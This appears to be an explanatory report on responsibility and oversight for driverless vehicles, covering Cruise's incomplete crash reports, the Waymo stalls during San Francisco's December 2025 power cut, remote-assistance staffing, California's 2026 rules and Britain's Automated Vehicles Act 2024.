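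Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that nobody had been responsible for making sure every agency heard the same complete account. The chief legal officer said he had gone into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. The head of government affairs missed the preparatory meeting, and different people attended each briefing. Executives also showed the adversarial attitude in the messages, where they described themselves as "under siege" and worried about the company's "enemies".

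Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the day and discussed the dragging with city officials, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. But an employee who had attended the DMV meeting reportedly said afterwards that they were lucky nobody had asked. The firm interpreted such remarks as relief rather than proof of a plan.

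That may be right about the meetings, but the argument is weaker for the written reports. Sending a video does not explain why Cruise left the events after the crash out of a form that had a question about them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The software engineer Dan Luu offers a different defence: Cruise's behaviour was normal for a technology company and probably more open than that of most big ones. He may well be right, which would help explain why so many employees saw nothing wrong. But a company whose product can run somebody over needs the habits of an airline rather than a software firm.

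### The penalties and the injury

| Date | Consequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | The car's behaviour and the omission |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise submits a recall of 950 vehicles | The car's behaviour |
| Late 2023 | Chief executive resigns, nine executives are dismissed, 24% of staff lose their jobs | The aftermath |
| June 2024 | CPUC penalty of $112,500 | Incomplete account |
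| September 2024 | NHTSA consent order, with a $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement, with a $500,000 fine | False report |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | Cost and competition, according to GM |

The suspension took effect immediately, and the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Within days, Cruise had stopped driverless operations across the country. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the departures from Cruise. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000, when the fine could have reached $1.5 million. A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts a regulator's terms. A deferred prosecution agreement is one in which prosecutors drop a charge if the company meets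 their conditions.

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise failed to report. No authority fined Cruise for the physical causes of the dragging, a misjudged impact and a mislabelled map. The company dealt with the fault through the recall. According to the defect notice, quoted by NHTSA, the car may pull over after a collision when it should stay still. Cruise said its new software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

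Koopman thinks the poor communication, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down operations. The suspension order only partly supports him. The California DMV cited the omission as one ground, but another was that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. An honest company could have lost its permit on that second ground, but it would have had a better chance of getting the permit back, because the DMV would have had more reason to believe what the company said about the repair.

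### Checking that a fallback is safe

An operating organisation that has approved a fallback manoeuvre in general still has a duty to check that it is safe in the system's current situation. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who might be underneath. If the software has just lost track of a person, the car should wait for a human to look.

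In this crash, the wait for remote staff would have been short, because they connected within five seconds. The car's left-side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. If the car had stayed still and shown the operator that picture, the operator would have had the information and the time to keep it there. Cruise would also have needed to give the operator the authority to refuse the manoeuvre and a command to block it.

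If the link to the remote staff fails after a collision with a person, the car should by default stay where it is until somebody on the spot has checked underneath. Staying still can also be wrong, as on a level crossing, and a stopped car can block an ambulance. But after such a collision, finding out where the person is matters more than avoiding a minute's delay to traffic.

### Giving a full account afterwards

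The second duty is candour, which means telling those who oversee the system everything important about what happened, whether or not they ask. Accountability depends on it, because a regulator cannot judge conduct it does not know about. Britain has since made it an offence to give false safety information about self-driving vehicles, but a company can mislead a regulator without saying anything false. Cruise's video was genuine, but the DMV left the meeting without knowing about the dragging.

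Somebody has to state the worst known fact, make sure the regulator has understood it, and correct the account when new facts emerge. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior safety officer or engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report, and that a small team with a clear leader replace the 200 people in the emergency channel. It also recommended talking to the remote operators, who are the first to see an accident.

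Candour also protects people who were not involved in the original crash. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers knew that its cars could fail to detect a person underneath them, and its leaders chose to keep the fleet running. The DMV had the power to overrule them but did not have the full video until 13 October. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers around San Francisco with the same collision software until the suspension on 24 October.

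## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025: what readiness to intervene requires

Two years after the Cruise robotaxi did harm in San Francisco by moving when it should have stayed still, driverless taxis caused trouble there by stopping. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put out the traffic lights at major junctions. Cars run by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, stopped mid-ride. Torres (2025) reported that videos showed several of them in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

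Waymo's remote staff answer requests for advice from its cars, normally in seconds, but do not steer them. That Saturday, too many cars sent requests at once.

### Why the cars waited

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post of 23 December, gives the company's explanation:

1. When a traffic light is dark, the car's software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and drivers take turns.
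2. Sometimes the software also asks the remote staff to confirm its choice before the car goes.
3. With so many lights out, the cars sent a spike of these requests and the staff fell behind.
4. In some cases the late answers added to the jams on streets that were already overwhelmed.

The congestion may have made itself worse. Police officers had to direct traffic by hand, and a crowded junction with an officer waving cars through is harder for software to interpret than an empty one, so congestion probably led to more requests. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case.

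Waymo says in its post that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but not how many cars got stuck or for how long. Those figures matter more to an ambulance driver, because a hundred cars that each block a junction for half an hour can stop traffic across a district, however many others get through.

Waymo adopted the confirmation rule as a precaution in the early days of its service, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. The number of requests depends on how many cars are on the road and how many dark junctions each one meets, and Waymo had multiplied its fleet while keeping the rule. By the four-part test, a remote worker facing a long queue had the authority and the means to help each car but not the time. The managers who set the rule and the staffing had years to change them, and a large power cut is easy to foresee in a city prone to earthquakes.

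As the power cut went on and officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and update its training for emergency workers, which more than 25,000 had already taken. The main technical change was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also covered the update.

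The update should reduce the number of requests, but whether it makes the cars safer depends on how often the staff had been telling them to wait, a figure the blog post doesn't include. If staff almost always confirmed the car's choice, the check achieved little and Waymo can safely drop it, but if they often overruled the car, Waymo is removing the check in the conditions where it was most useful.

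### A fleet of 1,000 cars and 12 people

An invented example shows how a control centre that copes easily on an ordinary day can fail within minutes. A company runs 1,000 cars in one city. Each car makes one request an hour, and each request takes somebody 30 seconds to answer:

1,000 requests × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds of work an hour

30,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8.3 people busy

Requests sometimes arrive in clusters, so the company puts 12 people on duty. If the requests come at random, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives an average wait of about a second and a half, and more than four requests in five get an immediate answer.

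Then the power fails across the city, and each car needs help after every two minutes' driving. Twelve people who each give two answers a minute can clear 24 requests a minute. The whole fleet has to share those answers:

1,000 cars ÷ 24 answers a minute ≈ 42 minutes between one answer and the next

Each car drives for two of those 42 minutes and stands still for about 40, so at any moment about 48 cars are moving and 952 are blocking the road.

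To prevent a queue, the company would need about 200 people on duty, because each car would spend half a minute out of every two and a half minutes getting help. If a power cut like this happened once a year and lasted six hours, it would raise the average number of people busy over the year from 8.3 to only 8.5. A manager who plans from average demand would therefore see no reason to hire more people, and the centre would fail during the power cut, when the city most needed clear roads.

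The company could respond in several ways. The time that a car stands still for each request is the number of cars divided by the number of answers a minute, minus the two minutes of driving:

| Response | Cars on the road | Answers a minute | Minutes stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 24 | 40 |
| Double the staff to 24 | 1,000 | 48 | 19 |
| Cut each answer to 10 seconds | 1,000 | 72 | 12 |
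| Park 900 cars | 100 | 24 | 2 |
| Park 940 cars | 60 | 24 | 0.5, with no queue if requests arrive evenly |

Taking cars off the road works much better than adding people, but only if the cars can park without help. If each car needs a response from a person before it can leave the junction, it has to wait in the same queue before it can park.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, six weeks after the power cut, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told him that some of the company's remote staff worked overseas, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The office published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

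Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and the six other companies replied by letter, and some answered follow-up questions:

| Company | Where the remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay in the link, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
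| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 |

Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. When Waymo replied in February, it had never used the tool outside training.

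According to Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half are in the Philippines. Those who deal with collisions and the police all work in the United States, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo's staff in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, speak good English and take training on American road rules. Senator Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, because the rules of the road differ. The other companies require an American licence, although Motional makes exceptions for a few people who cannot get one because of a disability. Neither Waymo nor Markey has offered a comparison of how often staff in each country give wrong answers. That would be better evidence than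 a licence, which shows only that somebody once passed a general test.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. Motional came closest, writing that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now, but it did not give the total number of interactions.

Waymo argued that the number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well its software drives. A car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before anybody answers. This is a reasonable objection to counting every request as a failure, but Waymo could have reported how many requests left a car waiting, and for how long. Cars waiting for answers stopped traffic in December, and without those figures nobody outside the company can judge whether 70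 people are enough.

Waymo keeps detailed figures on requests by city and time of day, and uses them with forecasts of trips and mileage to decide how many staff it needs. Such forecasts suit ordinary days better than emergencies like the power cut. Waymo declined to share its ratios of staff to vehicles, its fallback procedures and its records of incidents involving remote assistance, saying that competitors could exploit them. That is a poor reason to withhold fallback procedures from a regulator, which can keep them confidential, but a better reason to leave them out of a letter that a senator may publish.

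All seven also assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. His office doubts this, citing an NTSB investigation. According to his report, the board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

The companies' assurance is plausible for hazards that the car can detect. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a route that a remote worker has suggested because a cyclist is about to cross it. The assurance is less plausible when the software refers a question to a person because it cannot resolve the question itself. If the car cannot determine whether a bus's sign requires it to stop, it has no reliable way to detect that "no" is the wrong answer. The worker who gives that answer has real influence over what happens, and can fairly share the blame if the pictures were clear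 and there was time to look at them.

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. He also announced legislation on where they work, what qualifications they need, how much delay their connection to the vehicles may have and what companies must report.

### How quickly people respond, and for how many vehicles

Most of the published figures on response times come from the companies. Waymo says that a car gets an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the delay in the link and the time a person takes to look and reply. It did not give Markey a worst-case figure. An average would hide the delays on a day like 20 December, because over the year the cars presumably got thousands of quick answers for every slow one.

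Markey's report concentrates on the delay in the link, citing research that suggests a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car at 30 mph travels about four metres, and one at Tesla's limit of 10 mph about 1.3 metres. Tesla's staff may take direct control only when the car is stationary and the system has checked the connection. These limits make sense because a slow car with a short delay cannot go far before the operator sees what it is doing.

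Remote assistance is different, and Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make it dangerous. The delay between Waymo's cars and its overseas staff is a tenth of a second longer than for its American staff, which hardly matters when a car is standing at a dark junction. The 40-minute wait in the invented fleet is nearly 10,000 times the total delay on Waymo's overseas link. A law that limited the delay in the link but not the wait for an answer would not have reduced such a backlog.

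Seconds matter after a collision. Waymo's crash alerts are supposed to reach staff in about a tenth of a second, and the car is supposed to pull over whether or not anybody confirms the crash. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian underneath it when it pulled over, so a Waymo car needs to check that nobody is underneath before it moves.

Dividing Waymo's fleet by its staff gives about 43 vehicles per person. Human Progress, an advocacy site, takes this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations on their own. It contrasts Waymo with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

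The two ratios measure different things, because a Chinese safety operator with three vehicles could try to watch all of them, while Waymo's staff watch none continuously and take requests from a shared pool. The right number of vehicles per person also changes with the conditions. In the invented fleet, one person can support 83 cars on an ordinary day but only five during the power cut.

Waymo's staff do not have to keep a long, dull watch in which attention lapses, as it did in Tempe. But a staff member who has not been watching has to understand an unfamiliar scene in a few seconds, and never sees the car at all if its software fails to detect that it needs help.

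Companies also differ on how long a person can do the job. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Both have fatigue policies, but only a record of errors by hour of the shift would show whether 12 hours is too long.

### What the organisation needs in place

The power cut and the example suggest what an operating organisation should have ready before anything goes wrong. First, it needs live information about the whole fleet as well as each car. A worker answering one request sees only one junction, so somebody else on the shift should be able to see how many cars have stopped, where they are, how long the oldest request has waited and which districts have lost power. That person could then recognise 50 similar requests in five minutes as one problem that needs a single decision.

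The person watching that screen needs the authority to stop the fleet without persuading an executive. At Cruise, engineers had to leave that decision to two executives. Setting the thresholds in advance helps. The invented company might stop accepting passengers when any request has waited for two minutes, and order cars to park when the wait reaches five. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are in real time and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move work to another centre. This comes closest of the arrangements in the seven letters to what the power cut required.

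The communications link has to work in the same emergency, but a power cut can also disable mobile phone masts, so the cars might lose the link just when they need it. The companies say that their vehicles will then reach a safe state by themselves. Aurora also requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for instance by pulling off the motorway. An operator can test such a claim by disconnecting the link while its vehicles are in heavy traffic, on a closed course at first, and seeing where they stop. Waymo can move work between its four centres if one fails, but this does not help when all four are working and the queue is still growing.

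Extra staff are useful only if they can start at once. Waymo matches each request with someone certified for that type of request, so it cannot assign extra requests to whoever is available. Off-duty staff, supervisors and trainers would need to be certified in advance and stay certified. A pool of staff serving several cities can help wherever demand is greatest, but a crisis in San Francisco might slow responses to cars in Phoenix unless the company keeps some staff in reserve.

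Remote staff will not be able to move some cars, so people have to be able to reach those cars in person. Motional may send field staff when nobody can resolve a problem remotely. Tesla justifies remote driving partly because it avoids the wait for a first responder or Tesla employee to recover a car by hand. In a citywide jam, recovery crews get stuck too. If ten crews need 15 minutes per car, including travel, they will take two and a half hours to recover 100 stranded cars. The organisation could station crews around the city and show the police how to move the cars.

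Drills should match the size of the fleet. Waymo's confirmation rule had worked in smaller power cuts, which may have made it look safer than it was. A useful exercise would simulate, without warning, the loss of a third of the city's traffic lights at the busiest hour, with whichever staff are on duty. It should also measure how long managers take to pause the service.

Records need to include the time a vehicle spends waiting for help. Aurora starts recording a session when a member of staff opens the remote assistance software, so the recording misses any time the lorry has already spent waiting. An investigator would want to know when the vehicle first requested help, when a person saw the request, what was on the screen, what the person advised and what the vehicle did. The times would show whether a harmful delay came from an inattentive worker or an understaffed centre.

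### California's 2026 rules

California's DMV, which had suspended Cruise, adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules took effect in stages. The emergency provisions came into force on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the CPUC's separate robotaxi requirements did not change.

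A police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law has no driver to ticket, but can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it with the registration papers in the car or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's driving seemed to put someone at risk of injury. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

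This places the duty on the organisation, not on remote workers. But the regulator receives the notice through the company, and the Cruise case showed the risk of relying on a company's account of its own mistakes. An officer could avoid this risk with little effort by sending a copy directly to the DMV. Also, if the officer leaves the notice in an empty car, nobody may find it until the car returns to its depot.

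Other provisions deal with emergencies. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a two-way voice link between each car and the company, a response to emergency workers within 30 seconds, and access to a system for overriding the car manually. Each year, companies must update their plans for dealing with emergency workers. According to Inside Global Tech, those plans must explain how to remove a vehicle from the road, and the companies must support training.

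The 30-second limit applies to each call, so a company cannot meet it by averaging a slow day with many fast ones. To comply during a power cut, it will probably need to reserve some staff solely for emergency calls. The limit covers only the time to respond, so a firefighter who gets through in 20 seconds may still have to wait for the car to move.

Local emergency officials can also send companies an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the cars do not have to be gone by then. An earlier definition described these areas as places where driverless cars may not operate. The California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026) replaced it with one based on the company's duty to issue directions. Some commenters had objected that the draft's requirements went beyond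 the state law on these messages, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The DMV's announcement is stricter in tone. It says cars already inside must exit, no others may enter, and violations may lead to restrictions or suspension. It makes sense to set the deadline on the instruction, since no company can promise to clear a gridlocked street in two minutes. But sending the instruction promptly shows little about whether the cars can obey it. Suppose each of the 1,000 invented cars must cross three dark junctions to get out and needs a person's approval at each. The company could send its instruction in a second, but its 12 staff would then need just over two hours to give 3,000 approvals.

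The rules set licence and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, and require permits. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies these standards to both test cars and cars in commercial service. The DMV's summary includes no minimum staffing level and no maximum wait for a car that needs help. Well-trained remote staff would still have faced the same backlog in December.

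The DMV has other ways to deal with that problem. Companies must now report immobilised vehicles, so a repeat of the December power cut should produce the figures that Waymo's blog post lacked. When public safety requires it, the DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it operates. It could use that power to make a company show, before adding cars, that it has enough staff or good enough software to handle a citywide power cut. This would be better than a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles, which would penalise companies whose cars seldom need help.

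### Is an ever-ready human realistic?

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) criticises the "idealised picture" of a person who can always step in deliberately and with a full grasp of the situation. He considers this picture unrealistic and harmful, and attributes it to theories that equate responsibility with control, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. The criticism is only partly fair to them, since their tracing condition requires that somebody understand the system, not that this person be ready at every moment. It applies better to companies and regulators that treat the presence of a remote operator as a safeguard in itself.

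This picture is harmful because it helps turn remote operators into moral crumple zones. It can also reduce checks to a formality. Longo cites the concern that requiring a human in the loop encourages rubber-stamping. A worker who has approved 200 cars at dark junctions, with hundreds more waiting, is unlikely to study the next image carefully.

Longo would ask less of the individual and more of the organisation. He draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares moral responsibility to taking part in traffic. Drivers do not deliberate over every movement, yet we hold them responsible because they can generally recognise what matters, respond as their role requires and learn from praise and blame. A remote operator likewise needs a minimum level of competence, which the organisation has to sustain through clear displays, training and fair reviews. Longo wants those reviews to distinguish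 overload and lack of competence from deliberate violations and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. By Waymo's account, the late answers of 20 December look like overload.

An organisation risks setting the minimum at whatever its staff happen to manage. Competent staff can also be too few, as the 12 in the example were, and a review afterwards cannot shorten the queue. Longo accepts that a nominal supervisor without the power to change the outcome is not enough. In a robotaxi fleet, supervisors must keep that power even during the hours when most requests go unanswered. The cars must be able to clear a dark junction and park legally without requesting help, and somebody on the shift must be able to order them to do so before the queue forms.

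## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: dividing the driver's duties between two organisations

Much of British road law applies to the driver, who must obey signs, hold a licence, stay sober and deal with breakdowns. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, reassigns these duties for vehicles that drive themselves. One organisation, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a second organisation, the licensed operator, oversees the journey. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on regulations that the government plans to complete in the second half of 2027.

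### Who takes over which duty

| Driver's duty | Somebody in the driving seat can take over | Nobody can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Steer, brake, signal and obey the signs | Self-driving entity | Self-driving entity |
| Hold a licence and stay sober | User-in-charge | No equivalent in the Act |
| Keep the vehicle fit for the road | User-in-charge, for obvious dangers | Licensed operator |
| Deal with breakdowns and other problems | User-in-charge | Licensed operator |

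The self-driving entity will usually be the company that built the vehicle or its software. Its general responsibility is to make sure the vehicle continues to pass the "self-driving test", which is also required for authorisation. To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and conditions listed in its authorisation, which resemble an operational design domain.

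Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that depends on somebody watching the road therefore doesn't qualify, whether that person sits behind the wheel, as Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe, or at a desk. A car probably still qualifies if remote staff only answer its requests for advice, as Waymo's staff do.

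The government will define "safely" in a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists ten draft principles, such as anticipating hazards, responding safely to the emergency services and recognising the vehicle's own limits. They describe behaviour and set no numerical targets. The industry association techUK welcomes this approach, and its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) calls the proposed standard materially higher than that of the average driver. The principles should help an assessor judge a particular manoeuvre, but somebody will still have to decide how many bad manoeuvres to accept, by setting the kind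 of tolerance level that Simpson and Müller proposed for weapons.

The licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting problems during a journey and responding to them. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, it will also keep the vehicle roadworthy. Both organisations must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, suggests how to test a self-driving entity:

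- **Repute:** criminal convictions, references and any disciplinary record.
- **Finance:** enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to regulators and pay penalties.
- **Competence:** possibly a documented safety management system that defines each person's role.

The financial test matters because a bankrupt developer could leave thousands of vehicles on the road with nobody to repair their software. The Act lets the government withdraw the authorisation if the self-driving entity no longer exists.

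The Act sets no minimum number of staff for an operator and no maximum time to answer a vehicle that needs help, though regulations could add both. Without these limits, a company could pass all three tests and still be as short of staff as Waymo was during the San Francisco power cut.

### The user-in-charge

Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a journey. The person in the driving seat is an ordinary driver until the self-driving feature takes over, and then becomes the "user-in-charge". If the vehicle jumps a red light or fails to signal while it is driving itself, the self-driving entity answers for it and the user-in-charge does not commit an offence.

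The user-in-charge must still be qualified, sober, awake and in the driving seat. The Department for Transport says that the user may look away from the road and watch the car's built-in screen, but may not use a mobile phone. Users commit an offence if they let the vehicle drive itself when a careful user would have seen that its condition, such as a flat tyre, made this dangerous.

The immunity for driving offences does not apply if:

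- the vehicle has asked the user-in-charge to take over and the time allowed has run out
- the offence concerns where the vehicle stopped, and the user-in-charge chose to get out and leave it there
- the offence is failing to pay a toll or road charge
- the vehicle was driving itself outside its authorised conditions because the user-in-charge had tampered with it, or knew that somebody else had.

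A request to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand, must be noticeable to anyone who might legally be in the seat, including disabled people. The vehicle must keep driving safely while it waits, and remain safe if nobody responds. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over, and a car at 70 mph covers about 310 metres in that time. Ten seconds is longer than an attentive operator would have had in Tempe, but a user-in-charge may have been watching a film for an hour. The Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should also set a minimum time.

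If the vehicle hands over control too late for even a careful driver to avoid an offence, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity. This prevents a capability gap. But anyone who claims the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. They will need the vehicle's records to do so, which a company may hold.

### False and missing safety information

The regulator will depend on the companies for much of what it knows about their vehicles. Regulations may require them to collect data and share it with public authorities and insurers. The regulator can also demand specific information, or require a company to send a member of staff for interview. This power covers contractors and people abroad, so it could reach remote staff in a country such as the Philippines.

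| Offence | Who commits it | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to comply with a demand for information or an interview | The company, or a person named in the demand | 2 years |
| Giving false or misleading safety information, or withholding what the rules or the regulator required | The company | 5 years |
| Destroying or altering required safety information to keep it from the regulator | Anybody | 5 years |
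| Hiding a heightened risk through one of the five-year offences, if that risk then leads to death or serious injury | Whoever committed the original offence | 14 years |

Because these offences cover misleading as well as false information, they could apply to a report like Cruise's, which left out the dragging. They do not require a company to volunteer everything it knows, so the regulations on what it must report will matter a great deal.

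The Act provides two ways to prosecute individuals for a company's information offences. One relies on regulations, which may require each company to nominate somebody responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an offence, the nominee is guilty too, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. She can be guilty even if the company escapes conviction by proving that it took such precautions itself. The nominee must consent to the role, but the Act does not guarantee her access to the engineers or the power to hold back a report. A company could therefore nominate a junior compliance officer who signs whatever she receives. The regulations should require the company to nominate somebody with the authority to check the information.

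A senior manager is guilty only if he consented to the offence or connived in it, which broadly means knowing about it and letting it happen, so a manager who carelessly failed to ask is not guilty. The Act is stricter about advertising. A director commits an offence if his neglect allows the company to market an unauthorised car as self-driving.

The regulator can also impose civil sanctions. It can order a company to correct a failing, fine it, or make it compensate road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". That could cover motorists and firefighters stuck behind a row of stalled robotaxis. The regulator can also suspend a vehicle's authorisation over a single traffic infraction, and can do so immediately if the matter is urgent. Ministers may require police forces and councils to report incidents directly to them, whereas California's police notices reach the regulator through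 the company.

### A driverless lorry stops at night

Mondaq, the source of the muddy van example, also gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous lorry that stops on an overnight journey because of a problem it cannot resolve. Suppose, with invented details, that the whole scheme is in force, a software developer is the self-driving entity, and a haulage company is the licensed operator.

1. At 2:10 a.m. a steering sensor fails on an unlit dual carriageway. The lorry stops in the left-hand lane with its hazard lights on, although there is a lay-by 300 metres ahead.
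2. The haulier's control room receives an alert at once. The only person on duty is dealing with another lorry and opens the alert at 2:24.
3. She books a recovery truck but does not call the police.
4. At 2:31 a car hits the back of the lorry, and its driver breaks both legs.

The haulier had to respond. It had the information, the authority and the means to get the lane closed, and 21 minutes to do so. The woman in the control room had seven minutes after she opened the alert, so it is fair for her to answer for not calling the police. Her managers answer for leaving one person to watch every lorry.

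**Who comes under investigation?** The regulator would ask the developer why the lorry stopped in a traffic lane and whether it still passes the self-driving test. The regulator would also ask the haulier whether it broke its licence conditions. The police may consider whether the car's driver was careless. Separate government inspectors, like those of the NTSB in the US, can investigate the causes without assigning blame, and may interview a witness before the police do. Their report can include facts from which a reader could infer blame, but not an opinion on who is to blame.

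If neither the haulier nor anyone else overseeing the journey had been licensed, using the lorry would itself have been a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison if a vehicle used this way causes serious injury, and life if it kills someone.

**Who pays first?** The lorry's insurer does. Under Part 1 of the 2018 Act, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, the insurer is liable for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The car's driver does not have to prove that anybody was careless, but her own carelessness can reduce what she gets. If she loses £200,000 and a court finds her 25 per cent responsible because she was driving too fast for the dark road, the insurer pays:

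£200,000 × 0.75 = £150,000

The insurer might argue that a lorry that has stood still for 21 minutes is not "driving itself". The 2024 Act redefines that phrase to mean travelling with an authorised self-driving feature engaged, and it is debatable whether a broken-down lorry is travelling. But the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* includes accidents that an automated vehicle only partly causes, and the lorry was certainly driving itself when it stopped there. A court would probably side with the car driver, but she might wait a long time for her money. The government could remove the doubt by stating in the rules that a vehicle counts as driving itself until somebody takes charge of it.

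**Whom can the insurer pursue?** HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that the insurer can claim against anyone else liable under existing law. It might pursue the developer for the decision to stop in the lane, or the sensor's manufacturer for a defective part. It would probably recover little from the haulier, because the policy exists to cover the haulier's mistakes. If a court held the developer 60 per cent responsible for the £150,000 and the haulier 40 per cent, the developer would end up paying £90,000 and the insurer £60,000.

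If a user-in-charge had been in the cab, the lorry would have asked her to take over when the sensor failed. If she slept through the request, she would normally lose her immunity once the time for taking over ran out. But if the lorry then stopped in a live lane, breaking the rules on safely handling her failure to respond, she would keep her immunity for an offence that resulted from that stop.

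### Can the two organisations blame each other?

The developer could say that the lorry stopped as designed and that the haulier took too long. The haulier could reply that a better-designed lorry would have reached the lay-by. Mondaq points out that a maintenance company may also be involved, and that the haulier holds an ordinary goods vehicle licence, which carries its own maintenance duties. If each company keeps its own records and blames the others, the injured driver could spend years finding out whom to sue.

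The insurer's liability largely solves this problem for her, because she can claim without first establishing which company was at fault. The 2024 Act also makes it hard for both companies to escape sanctions. If a vehicle commits a traffic infraction, meaning something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human driver did it, the regulator can act against the self-driving entity without proving that the entity did anything wrong. The only exception is an infraction "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet its licensing requirements. There are four possibilities:

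| Cause of the infraction | Can the regulator sanction the self-driving entity? | Can it sanction the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's design alone | Yes | No |
| The operator's breach of its requirements alone | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Neither, for instance a vandal's damage | Yes | No |

Proving that the haulier was slow therefore doesn't help the developer unless it can also prove that the design played no part in the vehicle stopping in the lane. The regulator may use information from one company to investigate the other. The vandal example shows that the self-driving entity answers for an infraction even when nobody in either company was careless, although the regulator would presumably be lenient. The Act settles who is accountable, but not the philosophical question of whether anybody deserves blame.

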